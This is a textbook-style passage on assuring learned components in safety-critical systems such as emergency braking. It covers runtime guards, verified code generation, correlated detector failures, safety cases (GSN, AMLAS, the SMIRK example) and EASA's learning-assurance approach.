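Simplex is one version of the doer/checker pattern, in which one component acts and another checks the result. If the check fails, the system can switch to a proven fallback, produce a different output or shut down completely. *Planning for Mistakes*, another chapter of the same textbook, gives the example of a driverless train with a learned speed controller. A separate checker uses a gyroscope to measure how far the train leans in a curve and brakes if it leans too far. Because the checker measures the effect of the speed, it does not have to work out the ideal speed.

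This works because someone can write down what "too far" means. The same is true of some checks in the braking example but not others:

| Check | Can developers specify and prove it? | What they still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Is the commanded speed at most 60 km/h? | Yes | The brakes and the speed sensor |
| Is the car inside the permitted area? | Yes | The map and the satellite positioning |
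| Can the car stop within distance *d*? | Yes | The measured distance and the assumed deceleration |
| Is the weather within the operating domain? | Only partly | Sensors and often a learned classifier |
| Is that a pedestrian? | No | A learned detector |

Developers can derive the first three checks in the same way as the braking rule. For example, if they trust the car's sensors up to 40 metres, they might want the car always to be able to stop within that distance. Setting *s(v)* to 40 and solving for *v* gives a speed limit of 16 m/s, or about 58 km/h. If fog cuts the range to 20 metres, the limit falls to about 39 km/h.

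The check on the weather is less reliable. The National Academies' committee warns that a detector of the operating domain will also make errors if it relies on machine learning. The same applies to out-of-distribution detection.

The problem is worse for pedestrians. The proof of the switching rule assumes that *d* is correct. If *d* comes from the camera network and the network misses someone, the monitor uses the distance to the next visible obstacle, perhaps 80 metres away, and accepts the command. The car then hits the pedestrian even though the monitor worked as proved. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby explain that every such system acts on a model of its surroundings. In a self-driving car, learned perception builds this model, and they think nobody can assure its accuracy.

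Developers can reduce the problem by having the checker use lidar to measure whether anything solid is in the way, which is easier than deciding whether an object is a pedestrian. The checker would then brake for the woman with the large umbrella even if the camera network misclassified her as a bush. But it would also brake for a drifting plastic bag. Someone would have to specify which lidar reflections count as solid, and filtering out the bag without filtering out a child is again a perception task.

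### Programs that arrive with a checked proof

A checker can be fully trustworthy when the output is a mathematical object. Suppose a language model writes a program and a proof that the program meets a formal specification. The proof may be long and hard to find, but the checker only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones. Nobody has to trust the language model, because the checker rejects a faulty proof.

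Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, tested how often language models succeed at this. They collected 12,504 formal specifications in three languages designed for verification and asked the models for programs with proofs:

| Language | Specifications | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 82% |
| Verus, for programs in Rust | 2,334 | 44% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 27% |

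The success rates are not directly comparable, because the problems differ and the languages provide different amounts of automation. In Dafny, an automatic solver does much of the proving, so the model has to write less of the proof. But developers then have to trust the solver, which is a much larger program than the core that checks proofs in Lean.

In Dafny, the success rate on the narrower task of verification alone rose from 68 to 96 percent within a year. These figures date from September 2025 and probably understate what current models can do.

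If the checker rejects 18 percent of the Dafny programs, developers have to try again or write those programs themselves, but no incorrect program gets through. A confidence threshold, by contrast, lets some wrong answers through.

The remaining weakness is the specification. Suppose the developers want the car to brake exactly when *d < s*, but they write only half of this:

```
if brake is true, then d < s
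```

The checker would accept the program *brake := false*, which never brakes, because the specification's condition applies only when the car brakes. The full specification would rule this program out, but it could contain another error, such as using the dry-road stopping distance.

Developers could ask a language model to write the specification as well, but it might then make the same misreading in both the specification and the program. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) concludes that using different models can restore some independence for faults that the specification covers, but not for errors in the specification itself.

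Verified code generation could therefore produce the braking rule, the monitor and the switching logic, but not a proof that the network detects every pedestrian, because there is still no formula that defines a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

### Two detectors

If the checker needs perception, developers can at least give the car two detectors and make it brake when either one detects a pedestrian. The car then misses a pedestrian only if both detectors do:

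```
P(both miss)  =  P(A misses) · P(B misses, given that A misses)
```

Suppose two detectors, A and B, each miss 1 percent of pedestrians. If their misses are independent, together they miss only 0.01 percent. But if B also misses half of the pedestrians that A misses, together they miss 0.5 percent, 50 times as many. Adding the second detector then only halves the number of misses.

This much overlap can arise even if neither detector influences the other. Suppose 2 percent of pedestrians wear dark coats at dusk. Each detector misses half of them at random and detects everyone else, so each has a miss rate of 1 percent. Both miss the same quarter of the people in dark coats, or 0.5 percent of all pedestrians. For the same reason, engineers cannot multiply the failure rates of two reactor shutdown channels to find how often both fail. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent*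 (2026) traces this explanation to Eckhardt and Lee in 1985 and Littlewood and Miller in 1989, who studied separately written programs.

Redundancy also saves less testing if developers cannot assume that the detectors fail independently. By the rule of three, 300 pedestrians without a miss are enough to show that one detector misses at most 1 percent. With independence, two such tests, one for each detector, would support a joint miss rate of about 0.01 percent. Without it, developers have to test the pair together on about 30,000 pedestrians to support the same rate. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the failure rates required for aircraft.

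### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Engineers had hoped that failures would be independent at least in conventional software. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, the programs run in parallel, and the system uses the majority answer. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently.

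Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with one another. After each program had passed 200 random acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on the same million random inputs. A 28th program, which had already been through several million tests, supplied the correct answers.

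The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, while independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced about 126 such cases. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

Students at different universities still made the same mistakes. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from California failed on all of those and 613 others. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would probably have had none in common.

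About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can give the wrong result with limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson do not blame the specification for these faults.

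They caution that their result comes from one small program written by students. It shows that calculations assuming the versions fail independently can overestimate reliability, but it does not prove that N-version programming is useless.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting 69 programs passed the entry tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if the programs had failed independently. Many of these failures came from parts of the specification that were especially hard or ambiguous.

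Majority voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures by two-thirds, from 387 for a single program to 131, and 68 percent of the possible groups of three never failed. If the programs had failed independently, voting would have cut the average to about 0.3, a reduction of more than 99.9 percent.

### Correlated errors between networks

Learned predictors can also fail together because they are often trained on the same data. *Planning for Mistakes* notes that such models tend to rely on the same accidental patterns and make similar mistakes. Buying the detectors from different companies may not help much. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* calls company labels weak evidence of independence, since companies train on overlapping public data and may start from the same base models. It also cites a finding by Goel and colleagues that models' errors become more correlated as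 the models become more capable.

There is also evidence that developers can reduce the correlation. *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems* (2024) reports on classifiers that were given separate training data and separate input features. It measures how far their errors overlap by the covariance, the amount by which the rate of joint errors differs from what independence predicts:

```
P(both wrong)  =  P(A wrong) · P(B wrong)  +  covariance
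```

Two identical classifiers that are right 60 percent of the time have a covariance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The measured covariances were around 0.01, about 4 percent of that maximum.

This is a good result, but even a small correlation matters for a safety function. If two detectors each miss 1 percent of pedestrians, the maximum covariance of their misses is about 0.0099. If the actual covariance were 4 percent of this maximum, both detectors would miss about 0.05 percent of pedestrians, five times the rate under independence. Developers can learn the real figure only by testing both detectors on the same pedestrians.

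Car developers could aim for such separation by pairing a camera network with a lidar detector and training the two on different drives. They would still have to look for anything the two share. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* describes two procedures for checking satellite data that imported the same table of constants. The table contained errors, so both procedures were wrong in the same places, and comparing them could not reveal the errors. Someone found the errors only by comparing the results with the definitions in the original catalogue. Two pedestrian detectors could fail in the same way if the annotators for both followed a labelling rule that left out people on parked motorcycles.

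### Minimising trust in the learned part

Bloomfield and Rushby have made the most developed case for basing the safety claim on systems outside the network. Conventional safety engineering requires people to understand the behaviour of critical components almost completely. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), they consider this infeasible for machine learning. They therefore recommend that developers rely on learned components as little as possible and surround them with layers of simpler systems, some of them conventional and highly assured, that guard against their errors.

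*AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025) contrasts designing the system so that a wrong prediction does no harm with trying to make the learned component itself trustworthy. It argues that attention has been moving in the wrong direction, from the "safe use of AI" to "safe AI".

The argument is strongest when the guard needs no learned perception. For example, a conventional program can keep a vehicle inside a geofence, a boundary on a map. The guard of a self-driving car in traffic has to perceive other road users, so it may need learned components. Adding guards helps, but developers cannot multiply their failure rates without evidence that the guards fail independently.

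In the running example, developers should prove the braking rule, enforce the speed limit and use lidar to check for obstacles. Many of the driving network's mistakes then no longer matter, and the assurance depends on the narrower question of how often the network commands something dangerous and the guard fails to notice. This is still a statistical question about perception, so the limits on measuring failure rates still apply.

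### What a guard costs

Guards sometimes intervene when they should not. If the monitor makes ten checks a second and raises a false alarm in one of every 10,000, the car would brake hard for no reason about 3.6 times an hour, and a lorry behind might hit it each time. Reducing these false alarms to one in 1,000 hours would require a rate of about one in 36 million checks. Adding a second detector makes the problem worse, because a false alarm from either one triggers the brakes.

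Developers may also weaken the guard to reduce false alarms, as Uber did before the Tempe crash when it delayed emergency braking by a second. Developers have to weigh missed pedestrians against unnecessary braking, and they cannot determine the threshold from a proof of the braking rule.

Even correct interventions can make a system less useful. A car that stops whenever its reachable set touches a pedestrian's might never get down a shopping street. Milder interventions keep the system more useful. The National Academies' committee suggests that a car unable to identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down and move closer, which may also give it a better view. Similarly, a train whose lidar fails might continue on its cameras at lower speed, with larger gaps between trains.

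Some tasks have no fallback that is safe in every situation. A car in a city can usually stop, but stopping in the fast lane of a motorway may cause the accident that the guard was supposed to prevent. An aircraft cannot stop, so Auto GCAS, which keeps fighter aircraft from flying into the ground, uses a predefined manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

For a network that detects tumours in medical scans, no default answer is safe, because a false "yes" can lead to needless surgery and a false "no" to an untreated cancer. The system can refer doubtful scans to a doctor, but this only helps if the doctor has time to examine them and does not just accept the network's answer. If the network misses a tumour with high confidence, the scan is not referred at all.

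## Building and testing a safety argument

Proofs, failure rates, confidence thresholds and guards each address part of the risk. Before the car goes on the road, its developers have to explain why these together make it safe enough, in a way that an assessor can check. This explanation is the safety argument, and with its evidence it forms a safety case. According to *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025), engineers in safety-critical industries have used safety cases for over fifty years.

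### Goal Structuring Notation

A long safety argument in ordinary prose is hard to follow. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), the most widely used alternative, presents it as a tree with a few kinds of element:

- A goal is a claim, which must be either true or false.
- A strategy explains how smaller claims support a larger one.
- A solution is a piece of evidence, such as a test report.
- Context, assumptions and justifications state where a claim applies, what its authors take for granted and why they made a choice.

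Here is a small invented argument for the camera network, with indentation in place of arrows:

```
G1  The camera network is safe enough for emergency braking
    Context:     city streets, up to 60 km/h, daylight or working street lamps
    Assumption:  the braking rule and the brakes work as specified
    Strategy:    argue over each way the network can contribute to an accident
        G2  It misses a pedestrian in at most 1 in 1,000 encounters
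            Solution:  no misses in 3,000 independently recorded encounters
        G3  It causes needless hard braking at most once in 1,000 hours
            (undeveloped)
```

"Undeveloped" means that the authors have not yet supported the claim. In a GSN diagram, a small hollow diamond marks such gaps.

An assessor can challenge each step of this argument separately, for example by asking whether the 3,000 encounters resemble city streets at dusk. The assessor can also object that the argument considers only missed pedestrians and needless braking. The network may also draw a box in the wrong place, and the car may then overestimate the distance, which could contribute to an accident. G1 therefore would not follow even if G2 and G3 were both true. The notation makes such a gap easier to find, but an assessor still has to look for it.

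### AMLAS

Developers don't have to invent the structure of the argument for every network. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, provide argument patterns, which are GSN diagrams with blanks to fill in, and a process for producing the evidence. They developed AMLAS at the University of York, mainly for networks that learn from labelled data and stay fixed afterwards. It has six stages:

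| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the learned component | Safety requirements for the component | The component meets these requirements in the stated surroundings |
| 2. Requirements | The component's safety requirements | Measurable requirements for the model; results of checking them | The measurable requirements preserve the intent of the original ones, and the model meets them |
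| 3. Data | Measurable requirements | Data requirements; three data sets; a log of how the team produced them; validation results | The data are sufficient |
| 4. Learning | Measurable requirements; development data and internal test data | The trained model; a development log; internal test results | The development approach is appropriate, and the model passes the internal tests |
| 5. Verification | The model; measurable requirements; verification data | Verification results and log | The model meets each requirement on inputs that played no part in development |
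| 6. Deployment | The model; system safety requirements; operational scenarios | Integration test results; a log of erroneous behaviour | The model still meets its requirements inside the whole system |

If a stage fails, the team returns to an earlier one. For example, if the network often fails in bright sunlight, the team may go back to stage 3 and collect more sunny images.

Stage 2 turns a requirement about traffic into one that testers can measure. In an example from the guidance, the component must identify pedestrians near a crossing "in their correct position" when the car is 50 metres away. For the network, this means that the box it draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10 percent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. To check whether meeting such requirements would keep people safe, domain experts review them or engineers simulate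 a system that meets them.

In stage 3, the team checks whether the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Hawkins and colleagues describe a network that recognises 43 kinds of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight levels of occlusion, which makes 16,856 combinations. The team may find that no image shows a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning, and must then collect one or justify the gap. The team must also hide the verification data from the developers, who might otherwise train the network to handle those particular images without fixing the wider problem.

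AMLAS therefore gives an assessor a trace from each requirement to the data and the tests. However, it sets no pass marks. It repeatedly requires data, tests and development methods to be "sufficient", and the developers have to justify what that means for their system. The argument also depends on the system-level requirements being correct, which somebody else has to argue for. The patterns include two further claims that the guidance does not develop and that are hard to support for a camera network. One is that the test platform represents the real one, and the other is that the model used in a formal proof represents the trained network.

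### SMIRK, a complete published case

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS to an emergency-braking system much like the running example. The system, SMIRK, is open-source software for a simulated car, and they published its complete safety case with the 34 documents that AMLAS requires. They believe nobody outside the York group had used the method so comprehensively before.

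SMIRK decides whether to brake as follows:

1. A radar detects an object and calculates the time to collision, assuming that neither the car nor the object changes speed or direction.
2. If this time is below four seconds, a network with about 7.5 million parameters looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image.
3. If it finds one, an anomaly detector checks whether the image resembles the training images.
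4. A set of rules checks that the result is plausible, for example that the pedestrian is not flying.
5. If the combined confidence is above a threshold, the car brakes at full power.

The operating domain is very small. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and moves in a straight line at a constant speed. At 70 km/h, the car travels 78 metres in four seconds, so the requirements mostly concern pedestrians within 80 metres.

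The hazard analysis found two dangers. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which is very likely to be fatal, but the driver can still brake. Or it might brake for a "ghost", which can also be fatal, and the driver can do almost nothing about it. From these, Borg and colleagues derived requirements for the network, including:

- identify pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93 percent;
- miss at most 7 percent of pedestrians within 50 metres;
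- draw a false box in at most 0.1 percent of images;
- in 99 percent of sequences of five images, miss the pedestrian in no more than one image;
- locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres.

The requirement for sequences is stricter than the 7 percent limit. If misses were independent and occurred in 7 percent of images, about 4.2 percent of five-image sequences would contain two or more, but the requirement allows only 1 percent. To meet it, the network could miss at most about 3.3 percent of images.

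These numbers have a weak basis. The 93 percent figure comes from an illustrative example in the AMLAS guidance. Borg and colleagues tested whether it worked for SMIRK, but they did not calculate it from a tolerable rate of accidents. The reliability model of Dong and colleagues is part of a framework that does start from a target for the whole system, which engineers divide among the components using fault-tree analysis.

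The team generated all its images in the simulator. Eight human figures each appeared in 616 scenarios with different speeds, angles and distances, 4,928 in total. Another 100 scenarios showed spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders, which the car should not brake for. The developers trained the network on three adult figures. The verification data contained three others: a woman in business clothes, a construction worker and a child. Finding a child after training only on adults is a harder test than finding the same adults in new positions. But the 1,848 pedestrian scenarios in the verification data show only three different people.

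One company led the development of the network, and engineers from another led the verification. For the tests of the whole system, they divided distance, speed, direction and appearance into ranges, which gave 2,430 combinations with a pedestrian. They chose 25 scenarios that together include every pair of values, and added 13 with simple objects. They then repeated all 38 with random changes of up to 10 percent. If SMIRK passed all 50 pedestrian tests, and the tests were a random sample of encounters, the rule of three would only show that it fails in at most 6 percent of encounters. But they chose the scenarios for variety, not at random, so the tests don't support even that limit.

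The development work also produced some less favourable results:

- The anomaly detector was so unreliable for close-up images that the team switched it off for objects within 10 metres.
- Some "false" boxes did contain a pedestrian but overlapped too little with the correct box. Braking would have been right, so the network's error rate was not the system's error rate.
- Simple shapes were poor substitutes for the things a car might mistake for a person. Borg and colleagues name this as one of their main lessons.
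- The simulator's only child was a boy, and its only road workers were men.

Borg and colleagues claim they provided sufficient evidence for the learned component in this domain, but warn that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle. They also found that even a system this restricted needed a large safety case.

### Looking for defeaters

A defeater is a reason to doubt part of a safety argument. An extension to GSN allows two kinds of defeater to be added to the diagram. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as a video in which SMIRK drives into a pedestrian. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for a claim without showing that it is false. For SMIRK, one undercutting defeater is that the verification data contain only three people.

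Another possible defeater involves SMIRK's anomaly detector. When the detector rejects an image, the car does not brake, and the software keeps ignoring the object whatever later images show. If a woman with a large umbrella looked unlike the training images in a single frame, SMIRK would treat her as an anomaly until she was within 10 metres, and perhaps until the collision. Borg and colleagues could reply that their operating domain contains no umbrellas and that the driver can still brake. Developers of a driverless car could not reuse the argument about the driver.

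Finding defeaters takes time that reviewers often lack. Yu and colleagues cite an air traffic control case of more than 500 pages with nearly 400 supporting documents. The review process in the GSN standard has four steps: understand the argument, check the notation, check that nothing important is unstated, and try to defeat the argument. Reviewers who spend most of their time extracting the argument from the documents may comment mainly on the presentation. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar and Hunter, 2025) sorts defeaters from actual cases into seven categories so that reviewers can search more systematically.

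Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield and Rushby developed, makes this search part of writing the case. Its manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), asks authors to look actively for defeaters, even by building a counter-case, and to record how they dealt with each one. It also asks for deductive reasoning wherever possible, so that a claim must be true if its sub-claims are. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) explains that side claims hold the extra assumptions that justify a step. In the invented argument above, the authors would add a claim about wrongly placed boxes and a side claim that the network has no other way of contributing to an accident. An assessor could then challenge the doubtful assumption directly, because the case states it explicitly.

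Test results can't imply a claim in this way, so Assurance 2.0 weighs them with confirmation measures. One of these, named after the economist John Maynard Keynes, compares the probability of a claim *C* before and after seeing evidence *E*:

```
log [ P(C, given E) / P(C) ]
```

Suppose engineers think a network is equally likely to miss 0.5 percent or 2 percent of pedestrians, and *C* is the claim that the lower rate is correct. After 50 pedestrians without a miss, the probability of *C* rises from 50 to 68 percent, and the measure, using natural logarithms, is 0.31. After 300 without a miss, the probability is 99 percent and the measure is 0.68, close to its maximum of 0.69. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) concludes that the amount of evidence needed depends on the case, for example on how critical the system is. Assurance 2.0 does not provide a general threshold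 either.

The same paper describes three ways to handle a defeater. The people making the safety case may defeat it, for example by testing the network on many more people. They may also mitigate it by changing the system, or accept it as a residual doubt if it is small enough to tolerate. If a significant doubt remains, the case has failed to establish its main claim.

### A number for assurance confidence

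Some researchers want to calculate assurance confidence, or how strongly the evidence supports a claim. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, do this for a network that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In subjective logic, an opinion about a claim consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With *r* observations in favour and *s* against, they are

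```
belief = r/(r + s + 2)     disbelief = s/(r + s + 2)     uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2)
```

In tests, the network detected 2,334 cones and missed 106. Dividing each count by 2,442 gives a belief of 0.9558 and a disbelief of 0.0434, which leaves an uncertainty of 0.0008.

Such a small uncertainty overstates how much is known about the network. The formula depends only on the number of observations, so copying every test image would halve the uncertainty without adding any information. If the 2,440 cones came from 50 drives, and only the drives were independent, the uncertainty would be 2/52, or 0.038, 47 times larger. The formula also doesn't account for wrong labels or missing weather conditions. Herd and Heinemann recognise this problem and add uncertainty for what they don't know about the quality of the data. The amount they add is a judgement, and it can matter more than the tests.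 An uncertainty of 0.2, for example, is what the formula would give for just eight cones.

The belief of 0.9558 also does not measure how strongly the tests support a claim in a safety argument. It is almost exactly the share of cones detected, while a claim is a statement such as "the network detects at least 95 percent of cones". If the cones were independent and the engineers had no prior opinion, the test results would make that statement about 93 percent likely, "at least 96 percent" only about 18 percent likely, and "at least 90 percent" practically certain. The belief is 0.9558 in all three cases.

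### Updating the argument on the road

A safety argument can also become wrong after deployment, for example when road crews start using cones of a new shape. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, introduced safety performance indicators (SPIs) to detect this. An SPI is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim no longer holds as stated. Lagging indicators count past harm or failures, such as accidents, while leading indicators give earlier warning, for example through a rise in low-confidence classifications.

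For the cone detector, Herd and Heinemann count a violation whenever the network misses at least half of the cones within a certain distance in one frame. They group frames into windows of ten and convert each window into an opinion with the formulas above. The update then

1. adds the new observations to the old ones, which reduces the uncertainty;
2. if there were violations, moves part of the belief to disbelief as an immediate penalty.

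The table shows a made-up calculation. It starts from the test results, with uncertainty raised to 0.2, and assumes that the share of belief moved in step 2 equals the window's disbelief.

| | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | 0.765 | 0.035 | 0.200 |
| After ten frames without a violation | 0.883 | 0.017 | 0.100 |
| After ten frames with three violations instead | 0.549 | 0.351 | 0.100 |

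After the bad window, about 70 frames without a violation would bring the belief back to 0.9. If the developers had kept the original uncertainty of 0.0008, the same window would have cut the belief to 0.72, and recovery would have taken about 4,500 frames. The initial uncertainty therefore also determines how quickly the belief rises after frames without a violation.

In Herd and Heinemann's simulations, belief in the detector's performance fell when violations occurred and recovered slowly afterwards, as intended. But a frame in which the network misses four of ten cones counts as a success, because it misses fewer than half. If a detector that found almost 96 percent of the cones in the tests began to miss 40 percent in every frame, belief in its performance would still rise steadily. The threshold has to match the claim, and Herd and Heinemann acknowledge that setting it may require extensive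 tuning. Their monitor also needs the true number of cones, which the simulator supplies. On the road, developers would have to use a substitute, such as disagreement between the camera and the lidar.

The penalty departs from Bayesian inference because Herd and Heinemann want a violation to have a prompt effect. The resulting belief therefore works better as an alarm, since it is not a probability that developers could compare with a tolerable risk. For instance, Herd and Heinemann suggest that a fleet operator call in more human supervision when disbelief passes a limit.

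### Objections to safety cases

The best-known objection to safety cases is that they encourage confirmation bias. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson argued that engineers whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence against it. She wanted them to try to show that it is unsafe.

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft's recent safety case had failed to identify the serious danger of fuel reaching a hot air duct. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that most of the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so the work became a paperwork exercise.

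Defenders of safety cases can reply that this was a bad safety case, and that a team with the same assumption would probably have done a poor hazard analysis under any other system. Haddon-Cave did not want to abolish safety cases either. He recommended shorter ones and proposed calling them "risk cases". The defenders' reply is reasonable, but if every failure counts only against the particular case, no failure can count against the method. Searching for defeaters is a better answer because it changes what the authors do. It works best when the searchers are independent and gain nothing from approval, since authors are unlikely to find objections that require doubting their own assumptions.

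Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA raised a different objection, to the calculation of assurance confidence. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017), they found that proponents usually supported a technique with an example in which it gave a plausible result. Graydon and Holloway looked for examples with implausible results and found them. Suppose, for example, that a method averages the confidence that each of ten hazards is controlled. If nine have a confidence of 0.99 and the tenth has 0.1, the average is 0.90, although the tenth hazard may be the one that kills someone. Graydon and Holloway concluded that such techniques need more validation before anyone uses them to decide whether to put a critical system into service.

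Proponents can answer that numbers make judgements explicit and help people notice changes. Herd and Heinemann's method leaves an auditable record of how each violation affected a claim. But the evidence for it is of the kind Graydon and Holloway criticised. It shows the confidence value moving in the expected direction in a few simulated scenarios, which does not establish that the value is right.

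Leveson also pointed out that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Britain introduced them for offshore oil and gas after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and 167 people died, but it also moved responsibility for offshore safety to a different regulator, so later accident figures cannot isolate the effect of the safety cases. The published examples for learned systems cannot provide this evidence because they mostly come from simulators, including SMIRK, the cone detector and SimLingo, a driving system that follows instructions in ordinary language. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents a GSN argument for SimLingo.

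Supporters rightly reply that other approaches to certification have hardly been tested by experiment either, but that is a weak reason to prefer safety cases. Researchers could at least test whether reviews work by planting known errors in SMIRK's public safety case, such as a misstated operating domain, and counting how many errors independent reviewers find with and without a list of common defeaters. They could test automated reviewers in the same way. In *LLMs as Judges*, four language models available by 2025 found some real problems in assurance cases, but they also invented some and made comments too general to be useful.

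### In place of exhaustive verification

Burton describes how a safety argument has to infer from test results that the camera network satisfies the weaker contract, which tolerates some mispredictions. Exhaustive verification would establish that the network behaves acceptably on every input in the operating domain, but developers know only that *E(S, M)* ≥ *VT*. Here *S* is a set of test inputs that satisfy the contract's assumptions, *E* is a result such as the share of tests that the system *M* passes, and *VT* is the validation target, the result developers need before they may draw the inference. A large enough sample would justify the inference if failures were equally likely for every input. They aren't, so Burton wants developers to combine test results with evidence about what causes the network's errors and how well the rest of the system catches them.

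A safety argument justifies this inference and includes the assumptions and conditions it depends on. An assessor can then reject one step without disputing the rest, and the operator can see which changes would invalidate the conclusion. SMIRK's argument, for example, no longer holds if a second pedestrian appears.

A safety argument proves nothing about inputs that nobody tested or covered with a proof, and it cannot reveal a hazard that its writers and reviewers did not think of. Organising the argument better does not strengthen the evidence either. If the only evidence about missed pedestrians is 3,000 encounters without a miss, the argument can support a rate of 1 in 1,000 but not 1 in a million. Developers who need the lower rate have to find other evidence, add a guard whose effect they can demonstrate, or require less of the network. Burton expects that a convincing argument will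 be impossible for many applications until developers restrict the situations in which the system has to work.

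## What certification bodies accept today

Regulators have begun to accept evidence about the data, the training and the finished network, without requiring developers to derive the network from its requirements. Aviation authorities accept this evidence only for learned components whose failure would do limited harm. The standards for factories and cars set no such limit.

### Learning assurance

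EASA concluded early on that checking code would not be enough. In a paper quoted by Aviation Today (2021), the agency wrote that the main challenge was guaranteeing that a network trained on a sample of data would perform adequately on new data in operation. It called its solution learning assurance.

According to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, EASA currently defines learning assurance as planned, systematic work to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the network meets its requirements "at a specified level of performance", generalises and is robust. Unlike the braking program, which either meets its postcondition or doesn't, a network can satisfy this definition and still make mistakes, provided its performance stays at the specified level.

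The objectives are in Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper on AI, from March 2024. They replace or extend the conventional evidence roughly as follows:

| Conventional evidence | What EASA wants for a learned component |
|---|---|
| Requirements that define the correct output | A description of the operating domain, and measurable performance targets |
| A trace from each requirement to the code | A record of how the team produced each version of the model, from the raw data to the final training run |
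| Structural coverage | Tests on independent data, quantified generalisation bounds, and evidence of robustness to small changes in the input |
| Code that reviewers can read | Technical explanations for engineers and investigators, and simpler ones for pilots |
| Tests on the aircraft's own type of computer | Evidence that converting the model for that computer has not made it worse |

Applicants choose the performance measures and have to justify them. The required generalisation bounds are difficult to provide, because the theoretical bounds for large networks are too loose to be useful. In practice, applicants would combine theory with extensive testing. EASA's research project MLEAP looked for practical ways to do this.

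### The W-shaped process

To the V of conventional development, EASA adds a second V for learning, which makes a W. For the camera network, the work would run in this order:

1. Engineers derive the network's requirements from those of the braking system and define its operating domain.
2. They collect and label images, check them against written data requirements, and divide them into separate sets for training, validation and testing.
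3. They train the network.
4. They verify the trained network on images that played no part in its development.
5. They convert it into the program that will run in the vehicle, and check that it still behaves as it did in step 4.
6. They integrate this program with the other software and test the whole system.

The first four steps form the first V and the last two form the second. Step 5 is necessary because developers usually train networks on powerful computers and run them on much smaller ones. To save memory, they might round each weight to a multiple of 1/128, which would change 0.0317 to 0.03125. Millions of such changes could alter some of the network's answers, so the test results from step 4 do not automatically apply to the converted program. If the developers later switch to another processor, they must reassess which evidence still holds.

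In a conventional V, reviewers can compare the code with the requirement above it. They cannot do this in step 3, so the tests in step 4 and the data checks have to make up for the missing comparison.

### No learned parts at Levels A and B

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will initially consider only networks trained on labelled examples before deployment, and will not accept them at design assurance levels A or B. The agency's reasons are the limited operating experience with machine learning and the lack of accepted assurance techniques. Applicants also cannot claim a lower level for a network merely because it is one part of a larger system.

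The statistics of rare failures support drawing the line there. The table applies the rule of three to the aviation targets for each level.

| Software level | Target rate per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed for 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| D | 10⁻³ | 3,000 (four months) |
| C | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 (34 years) |
| B | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million (3,400 years) |
| A | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion (340,000 years) |

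A hundred aircraft each flying ten hours a day would accumulate the hours needed for Level C in ten months and those for Level B in 82 years. EASA does not give this as its reason, and the targets are for failures of whole systems, which DO-178C does not require anyone to measure for software alone. But a pedestrian detector almost certainly contains faults, while a conventional program may contain no faults, so the detector's developers depend much more on measurement.

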